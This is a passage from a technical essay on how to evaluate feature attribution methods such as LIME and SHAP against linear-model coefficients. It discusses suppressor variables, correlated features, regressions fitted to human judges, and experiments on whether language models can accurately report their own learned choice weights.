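| Logistic regression | Euclidean similarity | 0.495 | 0.503 | 0.484 |
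| Naive Bayes | Spearman | 0.137 | 0.228 | 0.115 |
| Naive Bayes | Cosine | 0.012 | 0.031 | 0.198 |
| Naive Bayes | Euclidean similarity | 0.228 | 0.264 | 0.256 |

LIME and SHAP passed on all 20 linear regressions, with lowest scores of 0.747 for LIME and 0.845 for SHAP. They often failed on logistic regression and naive Bayes, and Rahnama and colleagues conclude that nobody should trust them in their current state for high-stakes classification.

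For logistic regression, a different method scores best on each of the three measures, and the differences in rank correlation are too small to mean much. A Friedman test, which checks whether some methods consistently rank above others across datasets, gave p = 0.83 for both logistic regression and naive Bayes. The differences were significant only for linear regression (p = 0.032), and a follow-up test attributed them to the gap between SHAP and permutation importance.

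SHAP scored 0.881 on the red wine data and permutation importance scored 0.143, which is suspicious. On a linear model, SHAP with an average baseline and permutation importance return the same numbers with opposite signs, so their scores should tie when the comparison uses absolute values. The two methods must have used different baselines, or one of them didn't run as described.

The cosines for linear regression don't fit the stated procedure either. Rahnama and colleagues write that they compared absolute values, but an average cosine of −0.342 is impossible if both lists are positive. If they kept the signs, the flipped sign of permutation importance would produce a negative score. LIME and SHAP, however, have a rank correlation of about 0.9 but a cosine near zero, which suggests that their signs were often wrong or that only one of the two lists kept its signs.

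Rahnama and colleagues define Euclidean similarity as 1 divided by the sum of the distance and a tiny constant, which prevents division by zero. An exact match would therefore score in the quadrillions and dominate any average. Their averages are all near 0.5 or below, so either no method ever reproduced the reference exactly or the program used a different formula.

### Why did logistic regression fail?

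Rahnama and colleagues suggest that LIME and SHAP may struggle because they fit a linear model to a predicted probability, or because classifiers have more complicated decision boundaries. Neither reason applies to logistic regression, because the methods explained the logit, which is a linear function of the features, like the output of a linear regression. A method that passes on one model should therefore pass on the other.

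The scores differ much more between datasets than between methods. These are the average rank correlations for logistic regression in the two studies, split by whether the dataset has any categorical features:

| Datasets | Study | LIME | SHAP | Permutation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 6 with only numerical features | 2021 | 0.75 | 0.67 | 0.71 |
| 6 with only numerical features | 2023 | 0.84 | 0.68 | 0.71 |
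| 14 with categorical features | 2021 | 0.39 | 0.28 | 0.48 |
| 14 with categorical features | 2023 | 0.01 | 0.01 | 0.03 |

So the failure is almost entirely in the datasets with categorical features, where all three methods did about as well as random numbers.

An attribution can score poorly because it defines contributions differently from the reference. Suppose the bank records housing in three columns of zeros and ones, with coefficients of 0.4 for owning, −0.6 for renting and −0.5 for living with family, and that 50%, 40% and 10% of applicants fall into each category. If the reference multiplies each coefficient by the column's value, a homeowner's contributions are (0.4, 0, 0). If the attribution first subtracts the column's average, they are (0.2, 0.24, 0.05), because not renting also distinguishes her from the average applicant. Both lists describe the model exactly, but their rank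 correlation is 0. Each additional category adds another column that is zero in the reference and nonzero in the attribution.

That mismatch probably explains some of the low scores in 2021, but it can't explain why they fell to zero in 2023, since both studies used contributions as the reference and turned categories into zeros and ones. Permutation importance scored the same to three decimal places in both studies on each of the six numerical datasets, but its average score on the other 14 fell from 0.48 to 0.03. The accuracy of the naive Bayes classifiers also changed only on those 14, dropping from 95% to 7% on the travel insurance data. Rahnama and colleagues evidently handled categorical features differently the second time, and a misalignment between columns would produce scores like these. The published numbers aren't enough to confirm this, but they give little reason to blame LIME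 or SHAP.

The study also varied the number of samples. For logistic regression and naive Bayes, accuracy rose up to 5,000 samples and then fell sharply at 7,000 on the Donors and Loan datasets. Rahnama and colleagues suggest that more samples widen the neighbourhood, which makes a local explanation more global. But a logistic regression's logit has the same slopes everywhere, so a wider neighbourhood shouldn't reduce accuracy. The researchers also chose 5,000 samples because that gave the highest average accuracy, so they tuned LIME and SHAP on the same score they used to judge them.

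## What fitted coefficients are true of

The comparisons so far used the fitted coefficients without any check that they were good estimates. Whether that matters depends on what the evaluator claims. In the loan model, debt's coefficient of −0.05 could mean that the model lowers an applicant's logit by 0.05 for every extra thousand of debt, which anyone can confirm by running the model twice. It could also mean that among real borrowers with the same income and number of missed payments, the logit of repaying falls by 0.05 for every extra thousand of debt. This second claim might be false because the bank had too few applicants to learn from, because its software penalised large coefficients, or because the model leaves out something that tends to go with debt, such as unemployment.

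The coefficient describes the model exactly, however badly the bank estimated it. Even coefficients drawn from a random number generator would exactly describe the resulting function. An evaluator can therefore use a model's coefficients to test whether an attribution method recovers a known formula, but they aren't enough to show which features matter for repayment, mainly because some features are correlated.

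### Nearly identical features

Suppose a model predicts people's income next year from their declared income (x1) and the income in their tax records (x2), which almost always agree closely. Here are three sets of coefficients and their predictions for someone with a declared income of 30 thousand and a recorded income of 29.9 thousand:

| Coefficients | Prediction | Sum of squared coefficients |
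|---|---|---|
| (1, 0) | 30.00 | 1 |
| (0.5, 0.5) | 29.95 | 0.5 |
| (3, −2) | 30.20 | 13 |

The predictions are nearly the same because each pair of coefficients adds up to 1. But a reader would conclude from the first pair that tax records are irrelevant, from the second that they matter as much as declared income, and from the third that a higher recorded income is a bad sign.

The data determine the sum of the two coefficients much more precisely than how that sum is divided between them. For two standardised features with correlation ρ, n people and an error variance of σ², each least-squares coefficient has a variance of σ²/(n(1 − ρ²)). At a correlation of 0.99, this is about 50 times the variance for uncorrelated features, so the bank would need about 50 times as many people to estimate the coefficient as precisely. The sum has a variance of 2σ²/(n(1 + ρ)), which falls as the correlation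 rises.

Ridge regression avoids extreme splits such as (3, −2) by adding a penalty proportional to the sum of the squared coefficients. Of the three candidates, it gives (0.5, 0.5), with both numbers shrunk slightly. This even split comes mostly from the penalty, and the result could be much the same if next year's income really depended on only one of the two records. The lasso penalises the sum of the absolute values instead. This rules out (3, −2) but penalises (1, 0) and (0.5, 0.5) equally, so small quirks in the data determine the split.

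A coefficient also changes when the bank adds or removes other features. If an outcome is the sum of two standardised features with a correlation of 0.9, both have a coefficient of 1. If the bank never recorded one of them, the other gets a coefficient of 1.9, because it also stands in for the missing feature.

The coefficients are still a valid reference for the model that has them. A linear model with coefficients (3, −2) has gradient (3, −2), so a method that returned (0.5, 0.5) would be wrong for that model, even if its answer looked sensible.

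Some methods could make this mistake. LIME can normally separate the two incomes because it adds noise to each feature independently. A variant that made realistic copies, in which the incomes move together, would have trouble separating them. With a correlation of 0.999, a variance of 1 for each feature, a total kernel weight of 50 and a ridge penalty of 1, it would return about (0.61, 0.38) for this model.

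### A feature that helps without predicting anything

More data eventually determines how weight should be split between two similar features. But no matter how much data there is, the best coefficients can still give a lot of weight to a feature that has no relation to the target.

A traveller steps onto a scale holding a suitcase. The scale shows their combined weight (x1), and a label on the suitcase gives its weight (x2). A model has to predict the traveller's weight. If the traveller's weight and the suitcase's weight are independent, the label alone doesn't help with the prediction. The best model is nevertheless x1 − x2, with coefficients of (1, −1), because subtracting the suitcase's weight gives the traveller's weight exactly. Without the label, if travellers and suitcases vary equally in weight, the best linear prediction leaves half of the variance in the traveller's weight unexplained.

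Statisticians call x2 a suppressor. It contains only noise, but the same noise is in x1, so the model can use x2 to remove that noise from x1. The problem also occurs in brain research, where a heartbeat may contaminate a sensor that picks up the brain signal and also reach one that doesn't. Haufe, Meinecke and colleagues (2013) warned in *On the interpretation of weight vectors of linear models in multivariate neuroimaging* that a surgeon who treated a classifier's weights as a map of brain function could cut in the wrong place.

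In one example, the best linear classifier gives the uninformative channel twice the weight of the informative one. The uninformative channel has a correlation of 0.04 with the class label, and the informative channel has a correlation of 0.83. Combining them raises the correlation to 0.92.

Haufe and colleagues also simulated 100 datasets, each with 1,000 measurements from 64 channels arranged in a square. The signal appeared in the upper left and lower left corners. A much stronger distractor, unrelated to the class, appeared in the upper left and upper right. They trained logistic regressions to tell two classes apart and compared several maps with the true map of the signal:

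| Map | Correlation with the true map |
|---|---|
| Coefficients, no penalty | 0.44 |
| Coefficients, penalty on absolute values | 0.65 |
| Coefficients, penalty on squares | 0.76 |
| Each channel's correlation with the class label | 0.87 |
| Coefficients after a transformation | 0.96 to 0.99 |

The penalties helped but didn't solve the problem. Across the datasets, all three models consistently put large weights on the upper right corner, where there was no signal. A significance test would therefore have confirmed the misleading weights.

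The transformation in the last row replaces each coefficient with the covariance between that feature and the model's output, divided by the variance of the output. Haufe and colleagues call the result an activation pattern. In the suitcase example, the output is the traveller's weight, which has zero covariance with the suitcase's weight, so the pattern is (1, 0).

Errors in the model carry over to the pattern. If a penalty shrinks the coefficients to (0.8, −0.6), the output is 0.8 times the traveller's weight plus 0.2 times the suitcase's. The suitcase then gets a positive value in the pattern even though its coefficient is negative.

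Neuroscientists have adopted the transformation. *Lifestyle and Transcriptional Signatures Associated with Ethnicity/Race-Related Variations in the Functional Connectome* uses it to interpret a model that predicts behaviour from brain connections. *Spatiotemporal Decoding of Explore-Exploit Decisions in the Human Brain* also uses it, but keeps only the absolute values because arbitrary choices, such as how the classes are labelled, can still affect the signs.

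### Attribution methods and suppressors

Haufe's group later applied the same test to attribution methods. In 2022 it published a benchmark of 100 datasets, each with 1,000 images of 8 by 8 pixels. The signal and the distractor again overlapped in one corner. The researchers trained logistic regressions on the images and applied more than a dozen attribution methods to the trained models. Each method's score was the probability that it ranked a pixel associated with the class above one that wasn't, so guessing would score 0.5.

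LIME and permutation importance levelled off at a median of about 0.6, even when the signal was strong enough for nearly perfect classification. SHAP did moderately well, and activation patterns came close to 1. The coefficients, which were also tested, highlighted the distractor. A gradient that reproduces them perfectly therefore produces false positives in this benchmark, although it gets the top score in Agarwal and colleagues' benchmark.

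Wilming, Kieslich and colleagues (2023), in *Theoretical Behavior of XAI Methods in the Presence of Suppressor Variables*, derived the results algebraically for two features. The target is −1 or 1, x1 is the target plus noise, and x2 is pure noise that has a correlation of c with the noise in x1. If the two noises have standard deviations s1 and s2, the best linear classifier has coefficients proportional to

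(1, −c s1/s2)

In an example with a correlation of 0.8 and variances of 0.8 and 0.5, the coefficients are (1, −1.01), so the uninformative feature has a coefficient slightly larger in magnitude than the informative one.

The gradient and LIME return multiples of these coefficients, so they give x2 a nonzero attribution. Permutation importance and SHAP also give x2 a nonzero attribution, except at inputs where SHAP's formula gives zero. Activation patterns and FIRM give x2 exactly zero. FIRM measures how much the model's average output varies with a feature when the other features are allowed to vary along with it.

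Deletion tests don't detect the supposed error. Wilming and colleagues show that removing the suppressor, x2, makes the predictions worse, so a test based on drops in performance rates it as important. This is expected if the test measures faithfulness to the model, since the model's accuracy depends on x2.

### Does the model use the suitcase?

In *Explainable AI needs formalization*, Haufe, Wilming and colleagues (2024) argue that a suppressor should get no importance. They propose a necessary condition, the statistical association property, which requires any feature a method marks as important to be statistically associated with the target on its own.

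The argument is that attributions can mislead the people who use them. Suppose a disease depends on blood pressure but not on age, and blood pressure normally rises with age. A good model subtracts the part of the reading that is due to age. A doctor who sees age listed as "important" might conclude that the disease becomes more common with age, or might distrust a model that is working well. Someone looking for a treatment or a new scientific hypothesis could be misled in the same way. A hiring model might give weight to a protected attribute in order to remove that attribute's influence from another feature.

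One reply is that the model does use the feature. If someone misreads the suitcase's label as 20 kilograms instead of 15, the model's prediction of the traveller's weight drops by 5 kilograms. An attribution of zero would hide this from an engineer deciding which inputs to check. A developer who removed the suitcase's labelled weight from the inputs would also get a worse model.

Haufe and colleagues question whether a model "uses" a feature when its output is independent of that feature. They are right that the prediction stays the same when the traveller picks up a heavier suitcase, because the scale reading and the label rise together. But swapping the suitcase changes both inputs, and a coefficient describes how the prediction changes when only one input does.

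So the dispute is about which change the user has in mind. Haufe and colleagues accept that most attribution methods aim to find the features a model uses, and that a developer may want this. But they deny that finding those features is enough for the purposes for which people usually promote attributions.

Their condition can also exclude too much. Suppose x1 is a household's income, x2 is its spending, and the target is its savings, which equal x1 − x2, the same formula as for the suitcase. Richer households tend to both spend and save more, but among households with the same income, those that spend more save less. If these two tendencies cancel out, spending has no association with savings. Spending then has no importance under the condition, even though a household that spends a thousand less at the same income saves a thousand more.

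An exact cancellation would be a coincidence, but it could produce data that look the same as in the suitcase example. A lack of association therefore doesn't show that changing a feature wouldn't affect the target. Haufe and colleagues themselves stress that nobody can fully interpret even a linear model without knowing how the data came about.

The condition also misses features that matter only through interactions. If the target is 1 when exactly one of two coin tosses is heads, neither toss is associated with the target on its own, although together they determine it. *XAI-TRIS* (Clark, Wilming and Haufe, 2023), a benchmark of nonlinear image problems, uses a wider version of the condition that also includes features linked to the target by construction.

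### SHAP with correlated features

When features are correlated, SHAP values can differ from a coefficient reference even with the right baseline and output, because there are two ways to fill in an unknown feature. Independent SHAP fills it in without regard to the known features, while conditional SHAP uses values that are likely given those features.

According to Wilming and colleagues, Lundberg and Lee proposed the conditional version in principle but assumed independence to make the computation manageable. Other researchers later developed ways to estimate the conditional version.

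Take the model f = x1, which ignores x2 completely. Both features have a mean of 0 and a standard deviation of 1, they follow a normal distribution with a correlation of 0.9, and the input is (1, 1). These are the expected outputs at each stage:

| Known features | Independent SHAP | Conditional SHAP |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0 | 0 |
| x1 only | 1 | 1 |
| x2 only | 0 | 0.9 |
| Both | 1 | 1 |

Learning that x2 is 1 makes it likely that x1 is close to 1, so the conditional expectation rises to 0.9. Revealing x1 adds 1 if it comes first and 0.1 if it comes second, for an average of 0.55. Revealing x2 adds 0.9 if it comes first and 0 if it comes second, for an average of 0.45. Conditional SHAP therefore returns (0.55, 0.45), while independent SHAP returns (1, 0).

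The coefficients and the centred contributions are also both (1, 0). Conditional SHAP has a cosine similarity of only 0.77 with either reference, although it has computed exactly what its definition requires. It ranks the features in the same order as the references at this input, but not at every other input. At (0.5, 1), it returns (0.05, 0.45), so the feature that the model ignores ranks first.

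Wilming and colleagues show that conditional SHAP does no better on suppressors, even though it takes the correlations into account. Suppose both weights are normally distributed with a variance of 1, the traveller is 1 unit heavier than average, and the suitcase is exactly average. Measured from their averages, the scale reading and the label are (1, 0). Given only the scale reading, the best guess is that the traveller accounts for half of the excess, so the expected output is 0.5. Adding the label, which shows that the suitcase is average, raises the output to 1. If SHAP reveals the label first, the label adds nothing. Conditional SHAP averages the two orders and gives the label an attribution of 0.25, although the suitcase's weight is exactly average and unrelated to the target.

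Conditional SHAP therefore satisfies neither a coefficient reference nor the statistical association property.

### True to the model or true to the data

The case for conditional SHAP is clearer with nearly identical features. Below are its attributions for the three models from the income example at the input (1, 1), with both features standardised and a correlation of 0.99:

| Coefficients | Independent SHAP | Conditional SHAP |
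|---|---|---|
| (1, 0) | (1, 0) | (0.505, 0.495) |
| (0.5, 0.5) | (0.5, 0.5) | (0.5, 0.5) |
| (3, −2) | (3, −2) | (0.525, 0.475) |

The three models make almost the same predictions for real people, and conditional SHAP gives them almost the same attributions. Independent SHAP gives them different attributions because their formulas differ, though those differences hardly affect the predictions unless one of the incomes is mistyped.

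Researchers describe this as a choice between explanations that are "true to the model" and explanations that are "true to the data". One argument for the first is that a feature shouldn't get credit if it isn't in the formula. Wilming and colleagues cite a 2020 paper that recommends independent SHAP on the grounds that the conditional version is flawed. One objection from the data side is that independent SHAP runs the model on combinations that never occur, such as a very high declared income with a very low recorded one. This is harmless for a linear model, which has no interactions.

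An auditor might also prefer conditional SHAP. If a lender's model ignores an applicant's neighbourhood but relies on features that reveal it, conditional SHAP would give the neighbourhood some credit. However, the auditor could not tell from the attribution whether the model uses the neighbourhood itself or only something correlated with it.

Whether to aim for attributions that are true to the model or true to the data can also depend on access to the model. Fonseca and Stoyanovich (2026), in *ExplainerPFN*, estimate attributions from a dataset and a model's predictions, without running the model. They point out that models with identical predictions can have different Shapley values, so no procedure could recover a particular model's values from this information. They aim to be true to the data instead.

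Their argument applies to independent SHAP. Conditional SHAP depends only on the model's outputs for inputs that can occur, so two models with the same outputs for all those inputs must have the same conditional attributions.

Being "true to the data" in Fonseca and Stoyanovich's sense also differs from what Haufe's group wants. They train their system on SHAP values of neural networks fitted to many synthetic datasets, so its output is roughly an average over plausible models. An accurate network would use a suppressor, so the system would presumably assign importance to the suppressor.

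By 2026 the disagreement had become mostly about what explanations are for. In the April 2026 version of their paper, Haufe and colleagues write that there can be several notions of a correct explanation, depending on what the user needs to know, and that no current method serves all of them. Their group still treats importance assigned to suppressor variables as a false positive, and *Minimizing False-Positive Attributions in Explanations of Non-Linear Models* (2025) extends the pattern approach beyond linear models.

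The distinction can affect how a developer responds to an attribution. If an attribution method highlights a watermark that is equally common in both classes of photographs, the model may be using it only to cancel noise. A developer could mistake this for reliance on a spurious cue, but *Feature salience* (2026) advises against dismissing or "correcting" such a model, since this could reduce its accuracy for no benefit.

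### Which evaluations suffer

An evaluation that compares a method with the coefficients or contributions of the same fitted model is safe from most of these problems:

| Problem | Effect on judging a method by the model's own formula | Effect on treating the coefficients as facts about the world |
|---|---|---|
| Too little data, a penalty or a missing feature | None | The coefficients may be far from the truth |
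| Nearly identical features | None for methods that vary each feature separately | The split between the features may be arbitrary |
| Suppressors | None for methods that vary each feature separately | An unrelated feature looks like a predictor |
| Conditional SHAP | A correct result gets a low score | Its credit for a feature is no proof of a link to the target |

Collinearity and suppressors therefore do not cast doubt on the scores for logistic regressions in Agarwal and colleagues' benchmark. Conditional SHAP does not explain SHAP's low scores there either, since the program apparently replaced unknown features with zeros. An evaluator who wants to test conditional SHAP needs a different reference. For normally distributed features, one can calculate it from the coefficients, means and covariances, as in the example that gave (0.55, 0.45).

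Benchmarks that define the correct answer by association with the target have the opposite weakness. If a model has coefficients of (1, 0) on two nearly identical features, both features are associated with the target, but the model uses only the first. A faithful method gives the second feature zero, which the benchmark may count as a miss. Clark and colleagues recognise this problem and use scores that penalise omissions less than false positives. A method that correctly reports the model's formula still loses points on suppressors, however.

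Nearly identical features distort an evaluation most when the evaluator uses one model's coefficients to judge attributions for another. With two such features, a model with coefficients (1, 0) and a model with coefficients (3, −2) can agree on almost every prediction, but an attribution that is exactly right for one will look badly wrong when judged by the other's coefficients.

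## Coefficients used to judge a different system

To test an attribution method on a neural network, an evaluator can fit a separate linear model and treat its coefficients as the correct attribution for the network. The evaluator can fit the linear model to the same data as the network or to the network's outputs.

It is better to fit the regression to the network's outputs than to the repayment records. If a programming error replaced every applicant's income with the same number before it reached the bank's network, SHAP would correctly give income an attribution of zero. A regression fitted to the repayment records would still have a nonzero coefficient for income, so scoring SHAP against it would penalize a correct attribution. A regression fitted to the network's outputs would probably have an income coefficient close to zero. Even then, the coefficients describe the network only to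 the extent that it behaves like a weighted sum.

### A perfect score for missing the main feature

Take f(x) = |x1| + 0.2·x2, where x1 and x2 are independent standard normal variables. The output rises as x1 moves away from 0 in either direction, much as a patient's risk might rise when blood pressure is very high or very low.

x1 accounts for 90% of the variance in the output. (The variance of |x1| is 1 − 2/π, about 0.363, and the variance of 0.2·x2 is 0.04.) But the best linear fit is 0.80 + 0·x1 + 0.2·x2, because positive and negative values of x1 are equally common and have the same effect. This fit explains only 10% of the variance.

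Suppose the evaluator uses its coefficients to judge attributions for the input (2, 1):

| | x1 | x2 |
|---|---|---|
| Reference (coefficients of the linear fit) | 0 | 0.2 |
| Gradient of f | 1 | 0.2 |
| SHAP with independently sampled features | 1.2 | 0.2 |

The gradient and SHAP both rank x1 first, so each has a rank correlation of −1 with the reference. A method that returned (0, 0.2) would get a perfect score despite assigning zero to x1, the feature responsible for most of the output's variation.

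With normally distributed features, each coefficient of the best linear fit equals the function's average slope for that feature. The slope for x1 is +1 for half the inputs and −1 for the other half, so the x1 coefficient is 0. The reference therefore depends on which inputs are in the data. If the evaluator had collected only inputs with a positive x1, the coefficients would be (1, 0.2) and the fit would be perfect. The gradient at (2, 1) would then get a perfect score, even though the function and its gradient are the same as before.

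### Accurate predictions from the wrong weights

A fit of 10% should warn the evaluator not to trust the coefficients, but a good fit doesn't show that they are right. The psychologist Robyn Dawes (1979), in *The Robust Beauty of Improper Linear Models in Decision Making*, collected evidence that linear models predict well with a wide range of weights, as long as the signs are correct. For each of several prediction problems, he and a colleague generated 10,000 sets of random weights with the right signs and applied them to standardised features. These are the correlations between predictions and outcomes:

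| What the model predicts | Random weights (average) | Equal weights | Regression weights, tested on new cases | Best weights for the sample |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Neurosis or psychosis | 0.30 | 0.34 | 0.46 | 0.46 |
| Graduate students' first-year grades | 0.51 | 0.60 | 0.57 | 0.69 |
| Later faculty ratings of students | 0.39 | 0.48 | 0.38 | 0.54 |
| Value of an ellipse, by a formula | 0.84 | 0.97 | – | 0.97 |

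On new cases, the fitted weights did worse than equal weights for both grades and faculty ratings. Dawes was arguing that simple scoring rules are good enough for many decisions, but the same finding is also a reason to doubt that a model shows how important each input is just because it predicts well.

For two standardised features X and Y, the sum X + 2Y makes Y twice as important as X, and 2X + Y does the opposite. If the features have a correlation of ρ, the two sums have a correlation of (4 + 5ρ)/(5 + 4ρ), which is 0.80 for uncorrelated features, as Dawes notes, and 0.93 for ρ = 0.5. A regression could therefore reproduce a network's outputs quite closely and still rank the features in the wrong order.

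The ellipses show that a good fit doesn't rule out interactions either. The experimenters gave each ellipse a value of ij + jk + ik, where i, j and k stand for its size, eccentricity and greyness. Every term is a product of two features, yet an equally weighted sum of the features correlates 0.97 with the true values. For an ellipse with i = 1, j = 1 and k = 5, the gradient of the formula is (6, 6, 2), so a small change in size matters three times as much as the same change in greyness, but an evaluator relying on the equal weights would conclude that the two matter equally.

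Weights matter more when features are negatively correlated. With ρ = −0.5, the correlation between X + 2Y and 2X + Y falls to 0.5. John and Edwards (1978), in *Importance Weight Assessment for Additive, Riskless Preference Functions*, point out that features are normally negatively correlated in real choices. If one flat is bigger, cheaper and quieter than another, people can choose it without weights. Once such easy cases are gone, the remaining options are better in one respect and worse in another.

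### SHAP on one model, coefficients from another

Suppose the bank trains a tree-based model, runs SHAP on it, and gets the same feature ranking as from the coefficients of a logistic regression fitted to the same records. The bank might take this as confirmation that SHAP works.

The match is weak evidence because two random rankings of three features agree one time in six. A strong predictor such as missed payments would also come first in almost any analysis of these records, including one that did not use the tree-based model. The agreement does suggest that both models learned a similar pattern.

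A mismatch is even harder to interpret. SHAP might have described the trees wrongly, but the trees might also have learned a curve or an interaction that the regression can't represent, or the two models might weight correlated features differently. The bank might also have compared SHAP's contributions with coefficients, which are different quantities.

A bank usually accepts a more complicated model because it predicts better than a regression. If it does, it has presumably learned something the regression missed. A faithful attribution should then differ from the regression's coefficients, but the comparison would count that difference as an error.

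### Regressions fitted to human judges

Psychologists had a version of this problem long before neural networks. To learn how clinicians combine test scores into a judgement, they fitted regressions to the clinicians' judgements and compared the weights with what the clinicians said they did.

*The Paramorphic Representation of Clinical Judgment* (Hoffman, 1960) describes two judges who rated the intelligence of 100 people from nine pieces of information about each person. Each judge also divided 100 points among the nine items to show how much each item had mattered. Hoffman compared these points with relative weights from a linear regression of the judge's ratings on the items. He calculated each weight by multiplying the standardised coefficient by the item's correlation with the ratings, then dividing by the share of variance the regression explained.

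The regression's predictions correlated 0.95 with Judge 15's ratings and 0.83 with Judge 18's. After allowing for the judges' inconsistency when they rated the same people again days later, the regression accounted for practically all the variance in Judge 15's ratings but left 18% of the variance in Judge 18's unexplained. Yet Judge 15's reported weights differed noticeably from the regression's on three of the nine items, while Judge 18's matched closely. One possible reason, suggested by Dawes's results, is that quite different weights might have predicted Judge 15's ratings almost equally well.

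Hoffman called such a regression "paramorphic", a term he took from mineralogy. Calcite and aragonite have the same chemical formula but different crystal structures, so they can't be told apart by formula alone. X + Y and √(X² + Y² + 2XY) give the same answer whenever X + Y is not negative, so we can't tell from such judgements which calculation a judge performs. This ambiguity is harmless for most attribution methods, because they describe how outputs depend on inputs, which is the same for both calculations here. The linear fit to |x1| has a worse problem, since its outputs are wrong.

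Hoffman warned that a regression can even assign nonzero coefficients to information the judge never saw. In the earlier suitcase example, suppose someone guesses the traveller's weight perfectly by sight. A regression of these guesses on the combined weight and the suitcase's weight fits perfectly, with coefficients of 1 and −1, although the person saw neither number. Hoffman's experiments avoided this problem by giving the judges only a fixed list of scores.

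Hoffman also discusses a psychologist who rated people's sociability from eight personality scores and claimed to look for patterns, with some scores counting only if two of them were extreme together. Hoffman built a model with products and curves to match this description. Its predictions had a correlation of 0.88 with the psychologist's ratings, compared with 0.91 for a plain weighted sum. Hoffman suggested that people may like to think of themselves as more complex than they are, though he conceded that he was generalising from one person. But as with the ellipses, a weighted sum can imitate a formula made entirely of products, so the psychologist might have used patterns slightly different from the ones in Hoffman's model.

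In a 1971 review, Slovic and Lichtenstein concluded that reported weights match regression weights poorly. John and Edwards later argued that this conclusion was no longer justified, if it ever had been, because many newer studies had found close agreement.

They also criticise using correlation to compare sets of weights. The weights (0.9999, 0.0001) and (0.5001, 0.4999) have a correlation of 1, although the first set puts almost all the weight on one feature and the second splits it almost equally between the two.

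### Asking language models for their weights

Language models now grade other models' answers, and researchers fit regressions to their verdicts too. *JudgeProfile* (2026) fits a logistic model with 87 attributes to each language model's verdicts and uses the size of the coefficients to measure importance. The judge also supplies the attribute values. When two judges preferred different answers, they tended to agree less about the attributes with large coefficients (a rank correlation of −0.38 between importance and agreement). Those attributes may drive the verdicts, or a judge who likes an answer overall may also rate its attributes more generously, and the coefficients would be the same under either explanation.

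Plunkett, Reddy and colleagues (2025), in *Self-Interpretability*, improved on the older studies by choosing the weights themselves. They invented 100 characters, each with one kind of decision to make, such as Macbeth buying a flat. For each character, they drew five random weights between −100 and 100, one for each attribute of the options, such as ceiling height. They then trained the language models GPT-4o and GPT-4o-mini on 50 choices per character, in examples that followed these weights but did not state them.

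The experiment involves three sets of weights. Plunkett and colleagues set the target weights, which exactly describe the rule that generated the training choices, but a model might not have learned that rule properly. They therefore had each model make 50 new choices per character and fitted a logistic regression to those choices to get the learned weights. To get the reported weights, the researchers asked the models how heavily they weighted each attribute and averaged ten answers. The models never made choices and reported weights in the same conversation, so they couldn't work out the weights from their earlier choices.

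| Correlation between | GPT-4o | GPT-4o-mini |
|---|---|---|
| Target and learned weights | 0.84 | 0.87 |
| Learned weights and the model's reports | 0.54 | 0.50 |
| Learned weights and reports by the original model, before any training | 0.10 | −0.01 |
| Learned weights and reports, after training on accurate reports for other characters | 0.74 | 0.75 |

The first row is the best evidence that the regression worked, because the regression could hardly have recovered the experimenters' random numbers unless the choices depended on them. The third row shows that the reports were not mostly common sense about what people like in a flat.

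The correlations are weaker evidence of detailed self-knowledge. If the learned weights are spread evenly between −100 and 100, a model that answered only +50 or −50 and always got the sign right would reach a correlation of 0.87. If it got 81% of the signs right, it would still reach 0.54. The models may well have known more than the signs, but these correlations don't show that they did.

In another experiment, Plunkett and colleagues used characters for whom they had set no weights. The models chose according to their existing preferences, so the only reference for judging their reports was a regression on 100 choices per character. Training on accurate reports for the original characters raised the correlation between the reports and the regression coefficients from 0.46 to 0.71 for GPT-4o and from 0.40 to 0.70 for GPT-4o-mini. This result is harder to interpret because there are no target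 weights to check the regression against, and common sense could influence both the choices and the reports.

Atkinson, Plunkett and Bau repeated the basic experiment with the open Qwen3 models in *Identifying Introspection From the Inside* (2026). Models of all sizes learned to choose well, but only the largest, with 32 billion parameters, began to report the new weights accurately. Two smaller models' reports were negatively correlated with their choices, which Atkinson and colleagues can't explain.

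They then tracked a 32-billion-parameter model during training. Early on, its learned weights had a correlation of 0.82 with the targets but only 0.25 with its reports. Later the two correlations were 0.92 and 0.83, although nobody had trained it to report anything. The learned weights were close to the targets at both stages, so a faulty regression is unlikely to explain the poor early reports.

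Atkinson and colleagues estimated each character's five weights from only 16 choices. They used the probability the model gave to each option, not just which option it picked, so each choice gave them more information. If the logit were exactly a weighted sum, five suitable comparisons would be enough to calculate all five weights. However, their regression penalised large weights, and with so few comparisons this could distort the weights of attributes that happened to vary little.

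Unlike Hoffman, they could also examine the judge's internal workings. They used a form of Integrated Gradients to measure how much each added parameter mattered when a model chose and when it reported. In 32 models with accurate reports, the two patterns had an average cosine similarity of 0.34, compared with 0.08 in 32 models that chose equally well but reported inaccurately. The groups overlap, so the test isn't reliable for a single model, but it gives some evidence that accurate reports and choices draw on the same parts of the network.

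A model can give an accurate report without observing itself at work. Singh, Linzen and Ravfogel (2026), in *Can LLMs Introspect?*, credit Plunkett and colleagues with strong controls against guessing from the question, but note that the models might be recalling stored facts about themselves. Plunkett and colleagues accept this possibility. Training on the choices could have taught a model both to prefer high ceilings and to describe itself as preferring them.

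### Checking a borrowed reference

The evaluator can start by testing the regression on choices or outputs it was not fitted to. For |x1| + 0.2·x2, this test would immediately show that the regression predicts poorly. The score needs to be compared with the judge's own consistency, since no model can fully predict a judge who gives different answers to the same question. Hoffman's repeated ratings measure that consistency, and an evaluator can repeat questions to a language model in the same way if its answers vary.

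The next step is to add curved terms and products to the regression and check whether it predicts new cases better. Adding x1² to the linear fit for |x1| + 0.2·x2 raises the explained variance from 10% to 89%. Fitting the ellipses would require products. Plunkett and colleagues report neither a test on held-out choices nor a test for interactions. A correlation of at least 0.9 between target and learned weights does not ensure that the model's choices are close to linear, although Atkinson and colleagues argue that it does. A model could also give a bonus to flats whose size and ceiling height are both above average or both below it. If the attributes vary independently, the five learned weights would hardly change.

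The weights also need uncertainty intervals. In Plunkett and colleagues' regressions, 50 choices leave each coefficient uncertain by at least about ±1.1 on the logit scale, assuming the attribute values are spread evenly over their ranges. A coefficient of 1.1 means that moving from the bottom to the top of an attribute's range triples the odds of choosing an option, so the order of two similar weights could easily be wrong. These errors partly average out over 500 weights, but they still lower the correlation with the reports.

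*Abstract Priorities, Concrete Rewards* (2026) estimated regression weights twice, from separate halves of the data, for people who rated AI responses. The weights from the two halves had an average correlation of only 0.02, whereas the reasons people reported for their ratings had correlations of 0.55 to 0.76. With weights this noisy, even perfectly accurate reports would be expected to have a correlation of only about 0.2 with weights estimated from all the data, so an evaluator who trusted the regression would mistake its errors for errors in the reports.

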